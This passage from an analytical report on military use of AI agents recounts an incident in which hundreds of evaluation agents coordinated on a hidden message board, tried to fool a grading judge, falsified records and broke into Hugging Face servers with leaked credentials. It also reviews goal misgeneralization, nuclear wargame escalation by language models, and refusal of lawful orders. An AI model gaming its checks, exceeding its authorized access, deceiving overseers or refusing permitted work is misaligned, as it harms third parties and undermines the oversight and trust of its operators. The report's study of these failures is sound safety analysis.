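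OpenAI's staff noticed parts of this activity. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed the agents' messages and forbidden internet access. A month later, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the package store. An alert the next day led responders to that run, but the on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' traffic brought the store down. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the gaps it knew of and resumed testing on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet see the significance of the agents' messages.

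Rebuilding the store erased the old messages but did not change what the models had learned. OpenAI had trained one of them, an internal research model, during the weeks when the message board and the route to the internet were open. It was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model, and OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for working with other agents. The internal model ran about 95 percent of the agents in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest, with its usual cyber safeguards switched off for the test.

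*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest account of what the agents did. Two of the researchers were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days with the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts. Their descriptions of what an agent believed or wanted are inferences from that text and from the agent's actions.

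On the evening of 8 July an agent concluded that its vulnerability could not yield the flag. It had noticed other agents using the same package store and posted a request for help. Within three hours 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents worked out the correct flag for any task in only hours. Wijk and colleagues think that submitting it would have earned a perfect score, because as they understand it OpenAI was not running the judge. The agents didn't know that. Under their instructions, they would fail if they used any other vulnerability, and they had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes the judge. They called an agent "poisoned" once it had seen its flag illegitimately, since they expected the judge to find evidence of this in its transcript.

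From the evening of 9 July until the attack, most of the board's activity was aimed at defeating a judge that did not exist. One agent with a large computing budget led this effort and sent out hundreds of assignments. Some agents tried to replace their target programs with easier ones. Others tried to falsify the records of their own actions or interfere with the grading.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. Agents reasoned that records of earlier test runs might reveal how the scorer worked, and that Hugging Face might hold such records. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online, and it shared them on the board. By the next afternoon agents were running their own commands on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part, including over 90 percent of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack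 began. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines.

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the attack coordinators that Wijk and colleagues had identified. Nobody has explained why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not realize that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. In the period Wijk and colleagues examined, the agents never found a general way past the judge they imagined.

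### What drew agents to the message board

For 198 of the 898 tasks, no model had ever produced a correct answer in OpenAI's own evaluations. These tasks were 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

The estimated number of impossible tasks is hard to reconcile with the number of unsolved tasks, some of which may be possible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that about 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be attacked through the specified vulnerability. That would be at least 269 tasks, but only 198 had never been solved. This may be because OpenAI, which was not running the judge in July, counted as correct some flags that agents had captured through other vulnerabilities.

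The 93 percent figure also doesn't distinguish the effect of an impossible task from the effect of time. An agent that solves its task submits the answer and stops, while one with an impossible task can keep searching until its budget runs out. Agents with unsolved tasks therefore had more time to find the board.

OpenAI also gave agents different limits on how much reasoning they could do, some far above what its customers can buy, and participation in the board rose with the limit. Because the agents did not choose their own limits, this is better evidence that long searches matter, provided that agents with high and low limits had equally hard tasks.

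After the attack, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning and actions in past training runs. Agents probed out-of-bounds infrastructure more often over the course of one of the runs that produced the research model, and cheating rose over the runs that contributed to the incident. The overall rate of unauthorized messages between agents stayed about level, but more serious ones, such as those passing on data the recipient should not have had, rose sharply.

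We would expect these trends if reward was strengthening out-of-bounds behavior, but growing skill could also produce part of them. A more skilled agent will recognize more openings and get further with each, even if it is no more inclined to look for them. To separate the two effects, OpenAI could train the same model again without the broken tasks, or with no reward for out-of-bounds successes, and compare the results. Its report describes no such experiment. The evidence about training also comes entirely from OpenAI, because its agreement with Wijk and colleagues excluded the origins of the behavior from their investigation. The social media post and the copied library show directly that training rewarded particular out-of-bounds actions, but it is less certain how much those rewards contributed to the events of July.

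The cooperation has a similar history. OpenAI trains its models to divide work among several agents through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool improvised other channels, typically after one agent left a note in shared infrastructure and another found it. Training then reinforced this behavior. OpenAI believes that the models had generalized from the official tool, where working with other agents is rewarded. If so, a desirable skill spread to a setting where the designers meant each agent to work alone. An armed force that staffs an entire network defense unit with agents will want them to cooperate, and it will face the same difficulty of teaching them which agents to work with and which channels to use.

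### What the agents were looking for

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents analyze the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its peak hour, on the morning of 11 July. The analysis could assign several reasons to each agent.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Getting the scorer's source code, information about it or access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution to the task, or transcripts of other runs | 89 |
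| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 must have shown interest in both the scorer and solutions or transcripts, so these figures cannot show which interest mattered more. When each agent was assigned one main reason, it was the scorer for about 60 and solutions or transcripts for about 30. Even these reasons can overlap, since an agent might want a transcript to learn how the scorer had treated it.

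The analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also run about 5 percent of the attacking agents. Wijk and colleagues had no time to inspect the classifications in detail, and they reported that the model had made errors elsewhere in the investigation. It overlooked a large amount of data for an early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. When one agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, the model did not plainly describe this as deceptive. The team noticed no instance of the model lying to them but could not rule it out.

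Only very large errors would erase the gap between 97 and 21. The 60 to 30 split is much less reliable because it depends on how the model classified ambiguous cases. The peak hour may also be unrepresentative, because the board was by then full of news about Hugging Face and later arrivals may have repeated reasons they had just read. The search for credentials began two days earlier with an agent that was trying to access a private dataset of another model's test runs, which looks more like a search for answers.

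Some evidence for the focus on the scorer does not depend on these 100 classifications. Most of the board's earlier work had gone into getting past the imagined judge. The leading coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's machines might be connected to the test targets, and it seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection.

The agents often recognized that they had no permission for the attack, but this rarely changed what they did. One wrote: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope and continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had mistaken the attack for part of the test, but this evidence comes from scans of only 10 to 30 transcripts, so it can't show what share of the 700 understood. These agents often had the kind of knowledge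 that William Marcellino of RAND worried AI lacks, a young Marine's knowledge of what not to do.

A few agents showed restraint. One called the activity malicious and did not take part. Another held back from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A third asked other agents on the board, rather than a person, whether it should email a researcher to request data, and dropped the plan when one objected that this would be social engineering. A search of all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

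### Agents that risked their own task

Many agents also did things that could not help them pass. Some tried to get information about how the scorer worked onto the board after their own runs had ended, too late to use it themselves. Others risked breaking their target programs beyond repair to test an idea for the other agents. Coordinators recruited volunteers for these experiments and pressured those that hesitated.

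An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to volunteer unless it believed it had nothing to lose, which was often the case. Recruiters looked for agents that were poisoned or had little of their budget left. One poisoned agent with a very large remaining budget objected at first and then agreed, writing, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent, which still expected to pass, removed its experiment minutes before submitting because the risk to its own task seemed too high.

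These cases suggest that the agents still gave considerable weight to their own scores and that most of the help required little sacrifice. Even such help needs an explanation, though, and Wijk and colleagues saw agents freely share discoveries that brought them no clear benefit. They did not notice any free-riding. Training for cooperation is one plausible cause. Another is that agents treated messages from the board as instructions, as the 25 with direct assignments may have done. An agent that obeys any message it receives would look generous when the message asks for help. The figure of 21 for helping other agents may also be too low, since an agent can help without giving that as its reason.

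### Stealing answers or studying the scorer

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to cheat by finding the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. The accounts overlap, since OpenAI also reports that agents tried to falsify records to hide the cheating from the evaluator, and Wijk and colleagues also found many agents looking for solutions.

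Operators can stop an agent that steals answers by keeping the answers out of its reach, because it still needs a correct one. An agent that studies the scorer needs only a favorable verdict, so it can target whatever produces that verdict. In a military operation, such an agent might tamper with the reports a commander uses to judge whether an attack succeeded.

The evidence somewhat favors Wijk and colleagues' account. Many of the agents were already very confident that their task was impossible. They had little reason to expect that anyone had stored a legitimate solution online, but a better understanding of the scorer might still have helped them pass.

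OpenAI also calls the incident an outlier that came from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that led agents away from their goal. An attack by 700 agents may well be rare, but the conditions that led to it are not. More than a fifth of the test was unsolved, OpenAI had deliberately trained for persistence, and agents had been leaving each other messages for two months. The same sequence of a blocked task, a long search and an attempt to get out had occurred on a smaller scale in May. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model regained administrator control of the package store with material that earlier agents had left there. This shows that the problem was not limited to one model, although it was not an independent repetition.

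OpenAI's argument about the missing safeguards is better. In a test it built afterwards, its production software and instructions cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Some of that protection would carry over to a military agent. But OpenAI's products also rely on filters that block dangerous cyber activity, which an offensive program such as ECHOTRIBBLE could hardly use. Its agents would also regularly face impossible tasks, whenever a target was offline, better protected than expected or no longer there.

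### Whether this was only reward hacking

One could object that all of this was ordinary reward hacking on an unusual scale. On this view, the agents were trying to pass a test, as models that cheat on coding exercises do, and had no goal of their own. They attacked Hugging Face because that seemed to be a way to pass. OpenAI takes roughly this position, pointing out that reward hacking has been present in AI systems for at least a decade and appears in all current frontier language models.

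Much of the record supports the objection. The agents repeatedly reasoned about flags, tasks and the scorer. Nearly all their attempts at concealment targeted automated checks, and Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from people. Some agents accepted the end of their own runs for the sake of an experiment, which a system intent on its own survival would not do. Reward hacking may also teach a model broader misconduct, but the July attack can be explained without that.

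Other evidence fits the objection less well. Two-thirds of the 100 agents showed an interest in infrastructure or credentials in general, and many had no clear account of how Hugging Face would help them. But such access is useful for almost any purpose, so an agent that wanted only to pass would also have reason to collect it. The unrewarded help is harder to reconcile with the objection, because a narrow drive to raise one's own score does not produce it.

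The objection also omits the fact that the July runs were evaluations, which measure a model without training it, so no reward reinforced what the agents did. They still pursued a passing verdict for days, despite limits that some of them had stated. The goal that best explains this is to get the scorer to accept their own results, and to some extent other agents' results, by any available route. OpenAI wanted an honest measurement of what its models could do with a given vulnerability. The difference between the agents' goal and OpenAI's is misalignment in the sense used for the brigade's alert-silencing agent, whether or not the goal is called the agents' own.

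The choice of remedy depends partly on the fact that the agents' goal was tied to the scorer. The agents had the correct flags within hours and probably would have submitted them if they had known that nobody was checking how they got them. They attacked Hugging Face largely because they expected a stricter check. A judge that reads transcripts is a sensible defense against reward hacking, and Wang and colleagues' version agreed closely with human experts. But once the agents expected such a judge, they tried to get past it.

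## Goals that fit the training and not the operation

An agent can earn reward exactly as its designers intended and still learn the wrong goal, if that goal and the right one call for the same actions during training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. It differs from reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward its designers never meant to give. The wrong goal stays hidden until conditions change, and in war an enemy tries to change them.

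### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration uses a video game called CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a large variety of levels, with 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. The reward was correct, but on every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. When the team put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

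The agent kept its skill because the obstacles had differed from level to level, so it had to learn to get past obstacles in general rather than memorize one sequence of jumps. But the coin was always in the same position, so "go right" earned the same points as the intended goal, "reach the coin." Langosco and colleagues expect an agent in this situation to learn whichever goal is easier. Going right is probably easier, since the agent doesn't have to recognize a coin and can make progress at every step.

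Counting coins would have hidden much of this, because the coin often lies on the agent's route. When researchers repeated the experiment for *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13 percent of levels without seeking it out, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. A military tester who counts targets hit could wrongly conclude that an agent is pursuing the intended target if that target often lies on the way to the agent's actual goal.

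The agent's goal might have been to reach the wall rather than to go right, so Langosco and colleagues built levels with a wall that the agent could pass through. All 114 times it reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The critic, the part of the system that estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The critic had learned to value getting to the wall instead of the coin, while the part that chooses actions had learned to go right.

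Another of the team's games is closer to cyber work. The agent earned points only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the team reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. If a cyber agent's training missions always required more access than it had, it might learn something similar and collect a hundred passwords for a mission that needs one.

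Langosco and colleagues distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence by comparing two explanations of an agent's path, that the agent is pursuing some goal or that it is following fixed responses that serve none. In a small grid world, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that an agent was goal-directed when it went to where the goal used to be. The probability was about 0.07 for an agent that had memorized its route and got stuck when it started from a different square. The calculation requires a list of possible goals and soon becomes unmanageable for larger systems, so nobody could simply run it on a military agent.

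In CoinRun, putting the coin in random places on just 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading coins over the rightmost 20 percent of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The problem was harder to fix in mazes, where an agent that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner kept heading for that corner until the training spread the cheese over quite a large area. In each case the researchers knew what to vary because they had created the problem on purpose.

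### An enemy who moves the coin

An enemy will look for situations that an agent's designers didn't expect and prepare it for. Suppose an agent's learned goal leads to the wrong action in 1 out of every 200 situations. A test of 100 randomly chosen situations has a 61 percent chance of missing the fault. The fault might hardly matter in peacetime, but an enemy who discovers one of those situations can create it repeatedly.

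The brigade's alert-silencing agent is vulnerable in this way. An intruder who can set off false alarms on healthy machines can get the agent to disconnect them. The intruder doesn't need to know anything about the agent's training and can find what works by trying different things and seeing which machines go offline. An enemy could exploit the wrongly set penalty for isolating the 100 hosts in much the same way.

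Armed forces also change their own conditions when they go to war, by moving headquarters, connecting to allies' networks and bringing in equipment that was absent in training. Because they can't practice real wars, their agents would have to learn largely from simulations and exercises, which have their own conventions. An exercise ends on schedule, and its network may contain nothing that belongs to a hospital. An agent that had learned to treat everything it could reach as a legitimate target would behave correctly in such an exercise. CNAS gives the broader example of a system trained for tactical success that has learned nothing about strategic stability or the risk of escalation.

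The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that more capable systems with broader training misgeneralize less often and less badly, much as people do. He points out that many of the known examples use very simple systems. Any current language model can explain why collecting keys and leaving the chests closed would be a mistake.

The 2 percent result supports him, since a small increase in variety had a large effect. He is also arguing against a much more extreme claim than any in this section, that AI agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity, and he accepts that lesser misgeneralization will occur. But a brigade can lose its supply server to an ordinary wrong goal, and an agent can make a mistake even when it is able to explain why it is one. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had written that the attack was outside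 their scope.

### What a commercial model brings with it

When a military adopts a commercial language model, the model already has goals from its developer's training, often on tasks such as coding. Whether such a goal suits an operation depends on how far the goal extends beyond those tasks.

Behavior learned in training can extend too far. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported on models that had learned to hack their rewards during training. By CNAS's account, these models also became more inclined to sabotage, deceive and cooperate with malicious activities in unrelated contexts. A model that cheats on a faulty coding test might have learned to exploit faulty tests, or something wider, such as breaking rules when doing so is rewarded. Both earn the same reward in coding, just as "go right" and "reach the coin" did in the game.

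When the researchers told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, the model did not learn to see it as breaking the rules, and so did not learn to break rules more generally. If this carries over to cyber operations, an agent trained to break into machines with explicit permission should be safer than one that learned to break in against instructions, even if both practiced the same techniques.

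This remedy leaves the hacking itself in place. CNAS says developers can deal with it through the instructions they give the model once it is deployed. That is a weak safeguard for an agent that works alone for days, because OpenAI's agents in July also had instructions about which machines they could touch.

Ordinary safety training was less effective. It produced models that seemed aligned on prompts like those in the safety training but remained misaligned on other tasks. An armed force that questioned such a model in a chat window might miss the misalignment, because an agent working on a network gets very different inputs.

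Some dispositions may also come from a model's training text. CNAS cites evidence that examples of misaligned AI in that text, including stories like that of HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, contribute to misalignment. It suggests that the familiar story of a military AI turning on its operators could increase the risk for defense models in particular. This is more speculative than the findings on reward hacking, but it would be fairly easy to test by giving a model the same task under a military and a civilian description.

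### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have looked for such dispositions by putting language models in charge of imaginary nations. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues made an early attempt in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). In each simulation, one model controlled eight nations for 14 days and chose among 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attacks. The team ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios, for a total of 150 simulations.

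"Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making" scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear action, so it takes 30 de-escalating actions to offset one nuclear action. In the scenario with no initial conflict, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. No model de-escalated significantly in any scenario.

These scores depend on the weights, so the raw counts are easier to interpret. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never took a nuclear action. In the scenario without a conflict, nuclear actions made up 0.21 percent of GPT-3.5's choices. The eight nations took about 570 actions in each two-week simulation, so this comes to 1.2 nuclear actions per simulation. For GPT-4-Base, which had no training in following instructions or in safety, the share was 7 percent, or about 20 nuclear actions per simulation.

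Xu and colleagues ran a far larger experiment in 2025, *Nuclear Deployed*. According to the survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), the experiment's 14,400 simulations showed that language models can act catastrophically and deceive on their own. Stronger reasoning often increased the risk. But capability can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 was more restrained than the weaker GPT-3.5 in Rivera and colleagues' simulations.

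In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once. In every turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The actions ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The percentages below show how often each model reached or passed each of four points on this scale.

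| Point on the ladder | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signaling, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The second row may overstate how often models used a weapon. Payne ranks a strategic threat above tactical use, so a model that jumped straight to the threat would also have passed the tactical threshold. If each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself, the last row represents one case for Gemini and two for GPT-5.2. Gemini deliberately chose all-out strategic war, but GPT-5.2 reached it through the simulation's random accidents, which sometimes replaced an action with a more severe one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear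 campaign in the other.

Deadlines had the most striking effect. GPT-5.2 passed the tactical threshold in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Its win rate against the other models rose from zero to 75 percent. A test without deadlines would have made the model look cautious. Payne built the deadlines into the scenarios, though, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

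No model chose any of the ladder's eight options for giving ground at any point in the tournament. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to yield. The game's rules may be partly responsible. Every game had a winner, decided by a knockout or by the final balance between the two sides. Conceding therefore mostly meant losing, whereas a real government can give something up and be better off.

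The newest and largest set of results comes from *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, which Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues published in August 2026. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. Varying the states and wording produced 9,514 prompts, and each model answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of responses, but they recommended nuclear threats far more often. Threats and use together ranged from 8 percent of responses for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM.

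A model that was restrained on average could still choose extreme actions. Gemini chose "no escalation" in 58 percent of responses and nuclear use in 1.9 percent, both the highest rates of any model. Restraint in a crisis also did not extend to other subjects. Claude never recommended nuclear use, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

Nuclear use looks rare in this study and common in Payne's, partly because this study's rate is per answer and Payne's is per game. If a model chose a nuclear weapon in 2 percent of its decisions, independently each time, it would do so at least once in 26 percent of 15-turn games. That is still well below Payne's figures. The rest of the difference may come from an opponent that also escalates, from the deadlines, or from counting threats as use. For a military staff that consults a model many times in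 one crisis, the rate per crisis matters more than the rate per answer.

### Playing a part

A model in a wargame may be playing a part or repeating what strategists have written, in which case its moves reveal no goal of its own. Payne's instructions gave the leaders personalities and described one as unpredictable. When Claude played that leader, it described its "unpredictable reputation" as an advantage. Rivera and colleagues suggest that models may escalate because scholars of international relations write more about how conflicts grow than about how they end, though they did not test this.

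The strongest support comes from Jensen and colleagues, who put different states into otherwise identical scenarios. Averaged over the models, the share of nuclear threats and nuclear use was 31.1 percent when the model advised North Korea and about 10 percent when it advised the United States. In a smaller sample, a quarter of the responses for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The models seem to be predicting what each state would do, since a fixed goal of escalating would not produce results that depend so heavily on the country.

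But the role does not fully explain the models' behavior. Given the same prompts, GLM chose nuclear options almost three times as often as ERNIE. Payne's models also responded differently to similar instructions. Gemini treated unpredictability as a strategy in 29 percent of its turns, Claude in 14 percent and GPT-5.2 in none. Training must have shaped each model differently, even if only in its idea of how a leader behaves.

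This difference would count as a learned objective only if it predicted what the model does next, as "go right" predicted that the game agent would pass through the wall. Much of the behavior is not that predictable. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of prompts. For 24 percent of prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some of the choices may also reflect the multiple-choice format. When the team added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation prompts, models picked it in 12 of 64 responses. Most of the alternatives the models proposed, in escalation and the other subjects, combined the listed options or attached conditions to them.

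GPT-5.2's behavior in Payne's games is a better candidate. A goal of avoiding a final defeat would explain why it held back while it still had time and escalated when time ran out. It doesn't explain as well why the model stayed passive in open-ended games it was steadily losing. There are too few games to tell whether the model had this goal or a simpler habit of treating deadlines as emergencies.

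Whether a model is playing a role or pursuing a goal matters less for safety than it first seems, because military users also give models roles to play. If an instruction such as "you are the operations officer of a force under attack" makes a model recommend a nuclear threat, the staff receive that recommendation whether or not a goal caused it. The distinction does matter for correcting the behavior, since new instructions may not change a learned goal.

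Wargames also provide little evidence about misalignment in the strict sense. In Payne's games the model is the leader, so it has no operator whose intent it could depart from. A better experiment would give the model a commander with a stated purpose and some obvious unstated limits, then vary the commander's personality, the deadline and the opponent separately. Models might still behave differently in a real crisis. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes that there is not yet a way to verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Two states that relied on such models might therefore be unable to check whether an arms control agreement between them would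 hold.

### Refusing orders, and deceiving on orders

A model can also fail its operators by being too restrained. Developers have often trained models to be helpful, honest and harmless. As CNAS points out, national security work regularly requires behavior that conflicts with each of these goals, such as withholding information from people without a clearance, deceiving an enemy and using force against selected targets. Suppose the brigade asks its agent to set up a decoy server with false documents to distract an intruder. The order is lawful and hurts nobody, but a model that has learned never to create false documents might refuse it.

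Outright refusals made up less than half a percent of each model's responses in Jensen and colleagues' study. GLM had the most responses without a valid answer, with 5 refusals and just over 200 unusable answers out of roughly 47,600. But a model that was reluctant to recommend force could choose "no escalation", which did not count as a refusal. The models were also answering questions about hypothetical crises. An agent with real tools might refuse an order to disable a real server far more often, or just as rarely.

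An agent that accepts an order and then carries it out badly, or reports it to outsiders, is worse than one that openly refuses, because a refusal at least alerts the commander to a problem. CNAS lists inappropriate whistleblowing as one way misalignment could appear. Secrecy makes inappropriate whistleblowing more likely, because an agent that sees only its own part of an operation may see a deception but not the authorization for it. A human officer in the same position would probably ask a superior before going to the press.

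Training a model to deceive only when it has authorization is harder than training it never to deceive. To avoid all deception, a model only has to recognize it. To deceive only with authorization, it must also establish, for example, that the order comes from the right person, that this person has the authority to give it, that the order covers this target, and that it is still in force. These four conditions can be met or unmet in 16 combinations, only one of which permits deception.

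If the training examples contain only two of the 16 combinations, orders that meet all four conditions and requests that meet none, then any one condition predicts the right answer every time. The model might learn to deceive whenever an officer asks and still make no mistakes in training, as in the coin problem. It would then wrongly deceive when a real officer gave an order for the wrong target, or when an order had expired an hour earlier.

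Adding the other 14 combinations to the training would help, as the randomly placed coins did, but the model would still have to rely on what it can see. An enemy can forge an order that makes all four conditions appear to be met. This doesn't work on a model that never deceives, because it refuses any order to deceive, real or forged.

A conditional rule is also harder to test than a flat one, under which any deception in the records is a failure. The tester has to know exactly who had authorized what at that moment, and to look both for unauthorized deception and for failures to deceive when it was authorized. Payne's games show how easily the line between authorized and unauthorized deception can blur. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time when little was at stake, but in the middle range of escalation, which includes the threshold for using tactical nuclear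 weapons, it went further than it had announced 70 percent of the time. The rules allowed this, since the announcements were meant for an opponent. A military would want an agent to use the same skill against an enemy, but not in its reports to headquarters. CNAS describes this as the need to keep authorized deception from spreading into unauthorized contexts.

According to CNAS, leading developers have responded by writing specifications that state whose instructions a model should prioritize and which limits always apply. These make the intended rule clearer, but the model still has to learn it from examples, and it can instead learn a simpler rule that also fits them.

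### Whose intent counts

All of this assumes that an agent's operators agree on what they want. In early 2026 the Defense Department and Anthropic, which makes Claude, clashed openly. CNAS attributes the clash partly to different views about how to address the reliability and alignment of models in military use, and sees it as a warning that such differences can keep the armed forces from adopting a model.

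When Rivera and colleagues published their study in January 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had policies against using their models for violence, high-risk decisions or military purposes. A model trained by a company with such a policy could behave as the company intended and still be badly misaligned with a commander's intent.

Suppose a commander lawfully orders an agent to disable enemy servers as it finds them, without asking each time. But the developer has trained the agent to ask a person before any destructive step, so it asks, nobody answers in time, and the enemy moves its traffic elsewhere. The commander would call the agent misaligned, while the developer would say it worked as designed.

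A strong argument for going by the commander's intent is that she answers for the result, knows the situation and acts under a government that voters can remove, none of which is true of the developer. If a company's preferences can override a lawful order during an operation, the company becomes part of the chain of command.

The developer, however, may know better where the model fails. A rule that the model must ask first can be based on testing rather than a moral view about war, just as a manufacturer may limit an engine's speed because of what happened when engineers ran it faster. A commander who overrides such a rule gets a less reliable weapon, which she did not intend either.

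Tests can help settle a dispute over a limit if the question is whether the model is reliable enough to act without asking, but not if it is whether a company should have a say in how a state uses force. The answer on reliability may also change with the next version of the model. CNAS's description suggests that the 2026 conflict was at least partly about reliability. But CNAS also finds few robust signs of whether current alignment work is sufficient, so either side would have struggled to prove its point.

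The law limits both the commander and the company. If the commander orders an attack on civilians, the agent should refuse, whatever she intends and whatever the company's policy allows. This is why an armed force can't simply train all refusals out of a model. But the law permits many actions that a commander may not want, so an agent that stays within it can still be misaligned.

For lawful cases, the most workable standard is probably the intent of the commander responsible for the mission, together with any limits the developer has disclosed and the military has accepted. Disclosure is essential because it lets the commander plan around those limits. For example, if a written rule says the agent will stop and ask before it disables a server, she can keep an officer on call. If the rule exists only as a trained tendency, she may not discover it until the agent stops.

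## How a learned goal differs from a human agent's private interest

Commanders have always depended on subordinates whose goals may differ from their own. Economists study this problem in principal-agent theory, where a principal, such as an employer or a commander, delegates a task to an agent. The agent is usually a person with private interests, which are things the person wants before and apart from the task, such as safety, pay or promotion.

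An AI agent with the wrong goal can look a lot like an employee who puts private interests first. The comparison is useful where nobody can measure what matters or write down every instruction. But it also suggests remedies, such as bonuses and punishments, that affect a trained system quite differently, if they work at all.

### Paying for effort that nobody can see

Delegation is hard because the worker knows things that the principal doesn't. Sometimes the principal can't see what the worker does after taking the job, which economists call hidden action. A network analyst on a flat wage might skim the logs instead of reading them, and her commander would see only a report that nothing was found. This temptation is called moral hazard. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) describes its effect as people working less hard on someone else's project than on their own. The worker may also have hidden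 information from before the job began, such as a contractor's knowledge that his last three products failed.

A commander who can't see how hard subordinates work can pay them for results instead. But results depend partly on luck, and most people dislike risking their income. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) uses a simple model to find the best compromise between motivating effort and limiting that risk.

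Output is a plus noise, where a is the worker's effort and the noise has variance v. Effort costs the worker c·a²/2, so each extra unit is more unpleasant than the last. The principal pays a fixed wage f plus a share s of the output, and r measures how much the worker dislikes risk. In terms of guaranteed money, the contract is worth this much to the worker:

f + s·a − c·a²/2 − r·s²·v/2

The last term is the amount the worker would give up to remove the uncertainty. The worker adds effort until another unit costs as much as it earns, so c·a = s and a = s/c.

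The principal expects to keep (1 − s)·a − f. The fixed wage only moves money from one to the other, so the best share is the one that maximizes their combined benefit:

a − c·a²/2 − r·s²·v/2

Replacing a with s/c gives

s/c − s²/(2c) − r·s²·v/2

This is largest when its derivative, 1/c − s/c − r·s·v, equals zero, so the best share is

s = 1/(1 + r·c·v)

If c = 1, r = 2 and v = 0.5, the best share is 0.5. The worker's effort is also 0.5, half the ideal of 1 that the principal would get if effort were visible. A full share would produce the ideal effort, but the worker would bear so much risk that the combined benefit would fall from 0.25 to zero.

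The compromise is necessary only because the worker dislikes effort and risk. Standard reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, so it has no equivalent of risk aversion, and effort doesn't reduce an AI agent's reward unless engineers penalize computation. With r = 0, the formula gives a share of 1 and the ideal effort, so AI agents would work as their employers want if hidden effort were the only problem.

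### The work that nobody counts

Most jobs have several parts, and some are easier to measure than others. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that in such jobs an employer can do best by paying no bonus, even for a part it can measure well. In their best-known example, a teacher paid according to her students' test scores may spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't cover.

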